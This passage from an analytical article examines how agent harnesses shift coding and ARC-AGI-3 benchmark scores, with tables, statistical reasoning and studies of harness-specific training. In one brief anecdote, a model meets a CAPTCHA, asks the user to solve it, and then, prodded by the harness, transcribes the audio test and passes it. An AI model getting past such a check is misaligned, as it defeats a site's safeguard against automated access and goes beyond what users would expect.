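| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 66.6% |

The scores differ by 2.1 points on average and never by more than 3.4, which is good agreement for separate runs whose reasoning settings may not have matched. But the order at the top changed, with Claude Opus 4.5 beating Opus 4.6 in one set of runs and losing to it in the other. The common harness made the scores reproducible to within a few points, but the gaps between the leading models were smaller than that.

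Imperfect grading adds to the uncertainty. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Rerunning the same program can't correct those errors.

### Comparing models over time

Commercial agents change often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.4 releases a week for Codex, 10.3 for Google's Gemini CLI and 10.0 for Alibaba's Qwen Code, compared with 0.8 for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Most of these agents update themselves or urge the user to update, so an evaluator who tests one model in January and another in June may be using quite different software.

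Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured the harness's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. They hosted Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server and ran it in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, twice per release, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. One update increased token use by 52% within a day and left the score unchanged at 26%.

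The 16-point range probably exaggerates how much the releases differed. The two runs of a task disagreed 12.3% of the time. A task with a probability $p$ of success gives different results in two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $p(1-p)$ averages about 0.06. Each release's score is an average over 100 runs, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.0615/100} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. Even if all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ by about 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the agreement between runs as ruling out chance, which is too strong. The harness does seem to have mattered, but by less than the raw range suggests.

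The ten-minute limit on each run may also partly explain the lack of improvement. Later releases took 18% more turns, so the limit may have cut off more of their runs. Releases with more new features tended to score higher, though they used more tokens.

According to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its commercial coding product, from high to medium on March 4, 2026. On March 26 a bug began to discard the model's earlier reasoning during sessions, and on April 16 a new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic withdrew that instruction four days later because it had hurt coding quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model weights had not changed. Anyone who tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code's default settings in both February and late March could have concluded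 that the model had become worse.

Evaluators can avoid this drift without a minimal harness by freezing the agent's version. Ben Sghaier and colleagues reinstalled old releases of Qwen Code, and anyone can do the same with other open-source agents. But a frozen commercial agent soon differs from the one people use, so it loses much of its appeal as a test of the real product. A small harness needs fewer updates, but mini-SWE-agent has changed too, so SWE-bench prints the mini-SWE-agent version beside each score.

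Even with a constant harness, scores can also rise for reasons other than ability. Some of the increase from 65% to 97% may come from models having seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

### Few people use a model in a bare loop

Programmers mostly use products such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, which add many features to the basic loop. The objection to a minimal harness is that it tests models under conditions hardly anyone will use, so the scores may be a poor guide to choosing a model. This matters because companies use benchmark scores to decide which tools to buy (Ganhotra 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

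Zhu and colleagues reply that a common harness shows which model contributes more under fixed conditions, while a product test shows which complete agent works best. They also reject using Claude Code or Codex as the common harness. Developers optimise these products for their own models, so a competitor's model would be working with software designed for other models.

Some benchmarks test products instead of running every model in a common harness. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from companies' private code, with 640 scored runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first, solving 38.8%. A buyer choosing between those combinations learns more from this benchmark than from a bash-only score, although ten tasks is a small sample.

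The reply is right about the two measurements, but it doesn't show how well one predicts the other. Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled evaluation to a written exam and say that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. They give no data for this, and DeepSeek R1-0528's jump from 33% to 57.6% is a reason to doubt it. Vals AI's results are more encouraging, with Claude Opus 4.8 leading GPT-5.5 by 6.0 points in mini-SWE-agent and by 9.4 when each ran in its developer's own agent. But a comparison of only two models is weak support for using minimal-harness scores to judge products.

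The model is also becoming harder to separate from the product. When a developer trains a model to work with the tools and prompts of the developer's own agent, the model learns skills specific to that harness. A minimal harness may leave some of these skills unused, to a degree that can differ between models.

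## How can an identical harness favour one model?

Models differ in the tools their developers trained them on, in how they handle errors and in how long they take, so the same harness can suit one model much better than another.

*Finding the Right Fit* shows how large the difference can be. It tested five models in four harnesses: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness (DSH), PI and one built from openJiuwen. It also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, making 22 pairings. Each pairing attempted 120 tasks of general terminal use from TUA-Bench, 99 professional tasks from ALE-CLI, and the 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 that don't need an H100 graphics chip. Across the three benchmarks, that makes 66 configurations and 6,204 scored runs, with one counted run per task.

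PI is a lean harness. It has four tools, for reading, writing and editing files and for running shell commands, and it sets no limit on turns. On Terminal-Bench 4, the models solved these numbers of tasks:

| Solved, out of 63 | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
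| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

An evaluator who had used OpenHands as the common harness would have reported that Claude solved five more tasks than GPT. With PI, the same evaluator would have reported that GPT solved twice as many tasks as Claude.

### Could the reversal be chance?

Claude's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $n$ tasks is

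$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Claude's lead in OpenHands, 36 tasks to 31 out of 63, is 7.9 percentage points with a standard error of 8.9, so the data don't establish that Claude is better than GPT in that harness. GPT's lead in PI is 30.2 points with a standard error of 8.5, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The change in the gap between the two harnesses is a better measure of unequal fit. In the notation used earlier for splitting a score into parts, with C and G for the two models and O and P for OpenHands and PI, the change is

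$$(c_{CO}-c_{GO})-(c_{CP}-c_{GP})$$

The models' general ability and the harnesses' general quality cancel out, so only the model–harness interaction and noise remain. The estimated interaction is 38.1 points, with a standard error of about 12.2. If there were no interaction, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about once in 500 comparisons.

However, five models and four harnesses on three benchmarks give 180 contrasts of this kind, and this is the largest. Among that many, a fluke of this size would not be very surprising, and the largest of many estimates usually overstates the true effect.

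Two other facts suggest that the interaction is real. All the runs used the same tasks, so some of the variation in task difficulty probably cancels, which would make the true standard error smaller. The gap between Claude and GPT also moved in the same direction on the other two benchmarks, by 11.4 points on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI. PI probably suits GPT better than Claude, though by less than 38 points.

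Using each developer's own harness wouldn't always have given the models their best scores. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT scored 2 to 5 points lower in Codex than in its best harness on all three.

### Habits that one harness tolerates and another punishes

The researchers also read the logs to learn why the same model did better in one harness than in another. In ten matched pairs of runs, they found 192 points where something failed and the model could have responded. The model began the response itself in 180 of them. It fixed the problem in 116 of the 133 cases where it diagnosed the fault or wrote a targeted patch. So these models could usually repair an error if the harness reported it to them.

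PI's shell has no default timeout, so if a command hangs, the model gets no output and can't act until the run's time limit expires. On Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, 34 PI runs ended this way. GPT-6 Astra set its own timeout on 56–67% of its shell calls in PI, so it was partly protected from hanging commands.

One TUA-Bench task shows the effect. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image, and it started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit. In PI, the command never returned, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no output file. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, checked the image and passed. Its success was partly luck, because the hung command had already saved the file.

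OpenHands caused Kimi a different problem. Its stuck detector ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. The detector ended 55 runs, 48 of them Kimi's, or about one in six of Kimi's runs in OpenHands. In those 48 runs, Kimi kept calling the editing tool without the required file content. On one task, Kimi had finished designing a solution but then sent the same malformed call four times, and the harness ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the loop in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

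A third habit is asking the user for help. On one task, GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. PI and DSH ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen sent a standard message telling the model to continue. After the second such message, the model transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and finished the task. openJiuwen raised the score by getting the model to continue past a point where many users would want it to stop.

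The lean harness was therefore not neutral. Leaving out a timeout favours models that set their own, and including a stuck detector penalises models that repeat malformed calls. But these mechanisms don't explain Claude's 17-task drop, and its cause is still unknown. The 34 hung runs are under 4% of the PI runs on those two benchmarks, and the researchers don't break them down by model. Claude also cost about $20 per Terminal-Bench task in PI, compared with $13 in OpenHands, which suggests that it was working for most of the time.

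### Missing features and shared limits

A model may also depend on something the harness leaves out. Some models work better when they can see their private reasoning from earlier steps, and a harness that discards it can greatly lower their scores, as happened in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Others rely on the harness to prompt them when to review their work or stop. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the KwaiKAT team, describes models that fail to plan for themselves without the prompts they had in training.

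Limits on output can also favour one model. If a model reaches the cap on the length of a single reply, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. The rule is the same for every model, but it mostly affects those that write very long replies. The researchers had to raise one such limit because OpenHands would otherwise have cut off replies at 16,000 tokens.

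A shared time limit also affects models unequally. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports tests of several model families on Terminal-Bench 2 with a small harness called Simple Strands Agent. Removing the time and memory limits typically raised scores by 5–10%. Letting models send several commands at once to save time helped Gemini and Grok, but Claude tended to use the saved time for longer reasoning about the combined commands. A harness that runs one command per turn under a tight deadline would therefore handicap Gemini and Grok more than Claude, though the paper doesn't give the size of the effect for each model.

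The companies that serve the models can add to the differences. Connection errors at the provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and the researchers scored those runs as failures. They attribute such failures to how well the harness handles interruptions. Kimi solved seven tasks in PI, but because of the lost runs, that count is a poor measure of what it can do there.

The choice of harness may hardly matter on easier tasks, because a model that can solve nearly all of them has few left to fail in a poorly suited harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models on 642 coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent, PI and OpenCode. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. Inkling's scores were lower and varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%.

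### Training on particular tools and formats

Many of these differences probably come from training. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's score can change after training in a particular harness. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, in each of four harnesses, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that leads to successful attempts. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in.

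| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points |
| PI | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |

Before this training, the model solved nine times as many tasks in Qwen Code, its own developer's harness, as in Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the low Codex score to unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar history handling and a different way of submitting patches. Even after training, the Codex copy solved fewer tasks than the untrained model had in Qwen Code, so most of the 22.6-point gain probably came from learning to operate Codex rather than from better programming. The other gains are less certain because, with 500 tasks, their standard errors are about 3 points. The 0.6-point gain is indistinguishable from zero.

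The untrained model did about as well in PI as in Qwen Code, so a lean harness can suit a model that its designers didn't have in mind. The results in *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) are less encouraging for minimal harnesses. They compared open models that other teams had trained further for coding, along with the models those teams had started from. Three of them began as Qwen3-32B:

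| Score on SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

In OpenHands, the three trained models are within 4 points of one another. In mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness, SWE-Lego leads Nex-N1 by 22 points, about eight standard errors. SERA has the highest score in OpenHands but is 11 points behind SWE-Lego in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues ran all the mini-SWE-agent tests themselves, but the trained models' OpenHands scores come from the models' developers, so small differences between those scores mean little.

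SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't parse. As a result, most of its runs contained no valid action.

Qwen3-32B was sensitive to its harness even before the further training that produced SWE-Lego. The original model solved 72% fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, whereas SWE-Lego solved 29% fewer. Thangarajah and colleagues blame the training for the dependence on particular harnesses because the original models' scores vary by fewer points, although Qwen3-32B's relative loss was larger. The training does seem to have changed which harnesses suited the model.

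Self-descriptive tools should reduce this problem. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that whether they do depends on how the model learned to use tools. They trained small Qwen models on simulated household tasks in three harnesses. The plainest gave a one-line description of each tool. The middle one added a list of the tools allowed at each step. The fullest also explained when to use each tool and how it worked with the others, and showed what the model was carrying.

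The researchers then replaced the 13 tools with five that could do the same things under different names. To go to a drawer, for example, a model now had to call `ReceptacleControl` with the action `navigate_to`, instead of calling `Go` with the drawer's name. The prompt described the new tools, but a seven-billion-parameter model trained in the plainest harness completed only 2.7% of tasks. The same model had completed 13.5% without training.

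With a second training method, the model trained in the plainest harness made invalid calls 81% of the time, often to tools that didn't exist, such as `GoTo`. The model trained in the fullest harness made valid calls 96% of the time, and its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. It had probably learned to read the tool descriptions, while the other model had memorised the calls. The fullest harness also gave other kinds of information, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. These were small models on simple tasks, and larger models may adapt better.

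*Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that larger commercial models have their own habits. GPT models did worse without their usual patch format, and Grok 4.20 had trouble with a tool that combined viewing and editing files. Telling Claude to make more than 50 tool calls stopped it from reasoning for too long before acting, but the same instruction led Gemini and Grok to make empty calls to reach the target. An evaluator who tested that instruction only on Claude and then added it to a shared prompt would have lowered the other models' scores.

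### What if developers train on the test harness?

Since mini-SWE-agent is public, any developer can train a model in it, and some already do. The KwaiKAT team used it, along with Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, for reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes a training environment built on a modified version of mini-SWE-agent.

A model trained this way has practised the conventions of the test, such as how it must submit its patch. If only one developer has done this, the common harness becomes something like a native harness for that developer's model. If every developer has done it, the comparison is fairer, but scores may rise over the years without the models improving as much in other software. Older models would also look worse than they are.

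It isn't clear how much of the benefit of training in a harness is specific to that harness. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks in a loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent. Its score on DeepSWE, run in mini-SWE-agent, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The model also improved in two harnesses it had not trained in, from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 and from one to five of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks in Claude Code. Much of what it learned evidently carries over to other harnesses. But they ran each benchmark in only one harness, so their results don't show whether the gain on DeepSWE would have been smaller in an unfamiliar one.

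Developers have a commercial reason to avoid specialising a model for one harness, because their customers use many. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in many small variants of one minimal loop so that the model's methods don't depend on any single version. The KwaiKAT team varies the tool names, the format of tool outputs and the prompts.

Varied training may not be enough to stop a model from favouring particular harnesses. Nex-N1's developers trained it on runs in several formats, and it still scored only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses and found no significant gain in a fifth, minimal one. Its scores in the four training harnesses still differed by about 7 points on average, compared with training gains of less than 1 point. The model solved fewer than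 10% of the tasks in any of the four, so the result may not apply to stronger models. Kimi K3 kept sending malformed calls in OpenHands even though, as Le and colleagues note, its developers varied the harness in training.

The training method may also matter. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tested models in a harness they had not trained in. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate recorded runs produced a valid submission on 17.7% of tasks, while one trained by reinforcement learning did so on 83.9%. But reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee flexibility, since Kim and colleagues also used it and their model still failed when the tools changed.

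An evaluator could check for this kind of specialisation by also testing the models in a private version of the harness that has the same functions but different tool names and a different way of submitting the answer. If one model's score drops far more than the others' in the private version, part of its public score probably came from familiarity with the public harness.

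## What happened when ARC-AGI-3 was run in two harnesses?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize tested every model in one minimal harness until OpenAI objected that this harness kept erasing what its models had worked out. ARC Prize then introduced a second harness. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second.

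### The games and the score

The games come without instructions. At each step, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to find out by experiment which shapes are objects, what its actions do and how to win a level.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, measures whether an agent completes each level and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline. Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. A model that scores 40%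 may therefore have finished more than 40% of the levels, but used more actions than the baseline on some of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, presumably because many testers left levels unfinished or took more actions than the median.

Anyone can play ARC Prize's 25 public games, but the official model scores come from a separate, semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* rates the public games as harder, but developers can practise on them. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same set.

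### Why ARC Prize started with a generic harness

ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026 with a harness that gave models no tools or special features. According to OpenAI, ARC Prize reasoned that a simple harness makes a model's shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between models fairer.

ARC Prize also had an example of a custom harness that worked on one game but not on another. In the hand-built Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A ranking that allowed such harnesses would partly have measured how well their builders knew the games.

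Two games are little evidence, though, and custom harnesses can also work on games their builders have never seen. ARC Prize runs a separate competition for open-source solutions, with its own private set of games. *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes an early winning entry from Tufa Labs, in which a small open model writes and runs Python in a live session, much as in the Duke harness. Tufa Labs later won the whole competition with a score of 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). So ARC Prize rewards custom harnesses but ranks them separately from the models.

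In the generic harness, early scores were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### OpenAI's objection

Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in another harness, so its low score on simple puzzles surprised OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers looked at Sol's attempts and saw that it thought for a long time before each action but still made little progress. They attributed much of this to two features of the harness used for the puzzles.

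The harness discarded all of the model's private reasoning after every action, but the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. Suppose, in an invented game, that a model works out that a red block copies its moves one turn late, and plans six moves to trap the block in a corner. It makes the first move and writes only "moving left". On its next turn, it sees the new grid, the move and the note, but not the rule or the plan, so it has to work out both again and may reach a different conclusion.

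The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation can hold at most

$$175{,}000 / 4{,}096 \approx 42$$

grids. After about forty moves, then, the model began to lose its earliest observations, which in a game without instructions may be the experiments that revealed the rules.

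OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's private reasoning available from one action to the next, and compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says it used fewer tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every turn.

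OpenAI ran this test on its own model, using 25 games. It changed both settings and reported only a combined score, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also measured the limit in tokens instead of characters, though OpenAI says this makes little difference because the grids take about one token per character. The gain is still large for a change that gave the model no information about the games, but it isn't measured from the official 7.8%, which comes from the semi-private set.

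ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, Sol and Opus 5 ran under slightly different conditions even in the common harness, which might explain part of Opus 5's lead.

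### General settings and harnesses built for the games

OpenAI's two settings, retained reasoning and compaction, aren't specific to puzzle games and would also be useful to a model fixing software or writing a report. In contrast, a harness built for the benchmark, like Duke's, can include a method for solving it.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, is of this second type. It has the model write each game's mechanism as an executable program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan its moves inside the program. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set. The same model on the same games therefore has three scores:

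| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, public set |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's generic harness | 13.3% |
| The same with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

The general settings added 25 points, and the purpose-built method added another 57. The 57-point gain is somewhat higher than a single attempt would produce, because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better score. These reruns are unlikely to account for most of the gain. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

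These scores can support opposite conclusions about Sol. Sol could evidently solve nearly all the public games when given the right method. But people supplied that method, and ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test whether an agent can work out for itself how to approach an unfamiliar problem. A score with general settings is easier to interpret because the model still has to come up with the method.

ARC Prize aims to give people and AI systems the same test, without extra information or strategy for either. Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning is easy to defend by that standard, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But the human testers had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code, as the combined performance of a model and its tools. In one maze game run in PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra wrote separate programs for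 navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen.

The human testers had no scratch pad either, whereas ARC Prize's generic harness lets models keep notes. The harness is therefore both more and less restrictive than the human test, because it removes the model's memory of its reasoning but lets it write notes instead.

### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

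In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The minimal one, called Standard, has the same interface for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called Provider Adapter, uses the context management that the developer designed for its model. For Astra, this means retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings from OpenAI's experiment.

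ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
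| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

Astra's best scores in the two harnesses are 37.2 points apart. The higher score, 99.9%, can hardly rise further, so apart from run-to-run variation, this difference is close to the full elicitation gap for Astra's best Standard score.

The Provider Adapter also cost 34% to 60% less than the Standard harness at every effort level. On the public and semi-private games that the model solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens. The Standard harness was simpler but cost more because the model used tokens to work out things it had already worked out.

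An evaluator would draw different conclusions about reasoning effort from the two harnesses. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points in the Standard harness, but in the Provider Adapter the scores at all six levels were within about 3 points of each other, partly because they were so close to the maximum. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences among the adapter scores may well be due to chance. Chance might also partly explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness.

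The score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", where the adapter may have had little private reasoning to retain. Compaction may therefore account for much of the improvement, or "none" may not switch reasoning off completely. A test with only one of the two features enabled would help to settle this.

Astra partly made up for the missing memory in the Standard harness by taking notes in a very compact shorthand, which it invented to record the state of the game, the positions of the controls and the moves still to come. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models use similar but less precise notes. So the Standard harness measures a real skill, deciding what to write down for later. A model can be good at the games but poor at this skill, and the Standard score alone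 doesn't separate the two.

### Why ARC Prize reports both

ARC Prize now publishes labelled Standard and Provider Adapter results side by side because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model plays when it can use the features its developer built for it.

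There are good reasons to keep both scores. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a test that removes it measures a condition few users will meet. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward, whereas anyone can read the notes in a Standard run. The adapter also depends on the provider's own features, so two companies' adapter scores may differ because of their context management as well as their models.

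Later results add a practical reason for keeping the Standard harness. These are the official scores for four models that ARC Prize has tested in both:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Fable 5.2. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score, since it is well above its 81.2% in the Standard harness.

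The adapter scores are all within 2.5 points of one another, so they barely distinguish these models. The Standard scores span more than 30 points, but that spread reflects both how well the models solve puzzles and how much they lose without the features missing from the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon lost about 48 points and Fable 5.2 only about 17. Some of Fable's lead in the Standard scores may come from better notes or from less dependence on retained reasoning.

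### Scores that mix the conditions

When ARC Prize published Astra's results, many readers saw its 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are from the semi-private set, but Astra's is from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's is from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

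In the Standard harness, OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7%, 55 points more than the 7.8% its old model, Sol, scored. The other 37 points of the 92-point gap in the comparison came from running Astra in the Provider Adapter, which Sol never had in an official test. Sol would probably have scored more than 7.8% there too, because the same two settings raised its score on the public games, but nobody can convert that public result into a semi-private score.

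TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. A 55-point gain in an unchanged harness is a very large improvement in the model. The harness also can't produce a high score by itself, because retaining reasoning only helps if the reasoning is good.

It is easy to make the same mistake with ARC Prize's current overview, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model even though the scores come from different harnesses. Sol's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16% date from July, before ARC Prize introduced the Provider Adapter. GPT-6.2's 100% is an adapter score. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.09% very probably is too, because the highest Standard score is Fable 5.2's 81.2%. The harness behind Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.44% can't be determined from the score alone. A plot of these scores by date would show a jump in the autumn that is partly due to the change of harness.

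A claim about Opus 5 almost certainly mixes the sets of games as well. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, the vendor of a toolkit for building agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness and compares this with the model's official 30.16%. Strands doesn't name the games it used, but its agent wrote scripts for 25 games, the same number as in the public demo, and outsiders have no access to the semi-private games. The 99.95% is therefore almost certainly a public score, while the 30.16% is semi-private, so the difference doesn't measure what the harness added.

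Strands describes its harness as minimal, and the central loop has only basic tools, such as a shell and file operations. But that loop runs inside a program written for ARC-AGI-3 and based on PRO-LONG. The program saves the latest grid to a file, adds every grid to a log and carries out the moves that the agent writes to another file. Each round starts a new agent, which can search the log and run its own scripts to analyse the game. Because the files preserve information between rounds, Opus 5 could do well without retaining its private reasoning. The code is public, which makes the score easier to check than most, but ARC Prize has not verified it.

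## Do model rankings survive a change of harness?

The same four models ranked in different orders in ARC Prize's two harnesses, although the Provider Adapter scores were too close for their order to mean much. Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks it often affects a score more than the model does, and found six ranking reversals in a small experiment. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* that the choice of model mattered about five times as much as the choice of harness.

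Both claims compare the size of model effects with the size of harness effects. Neither comparison settles whether rankings are stable, because a harness can raise or lower every score by a lot without changing the order of the models.

### Splitting the variance into three parts

The formula used earlier splits a score into an overall average, a model effect $a_M$, a harness effect $b_H$ and an interaction $c_{MH}$. If every model runs in every harness, the variance of the scores splits in the same way:

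$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \overline{a_M^2} + \overline{b_H^2} + \overline{c_{MH}^2}$$

The bars stand for averages over the whole grid. The model part is large if some models do much better than others on average, and the harness part is large if some harnesses do. The interaction part is large if particular pairings of model and harness do much better or worse than you would expect from their separate averages.

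Zhang and colleagues' experiment is small enough to work through by hand. Their minimal harness keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one condenses the history, looks up relevant earlier steps and retries some failed calls. The full one also checks each step and can return to an earlier state when it detects a problem. Each score is the average of two runs on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

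| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
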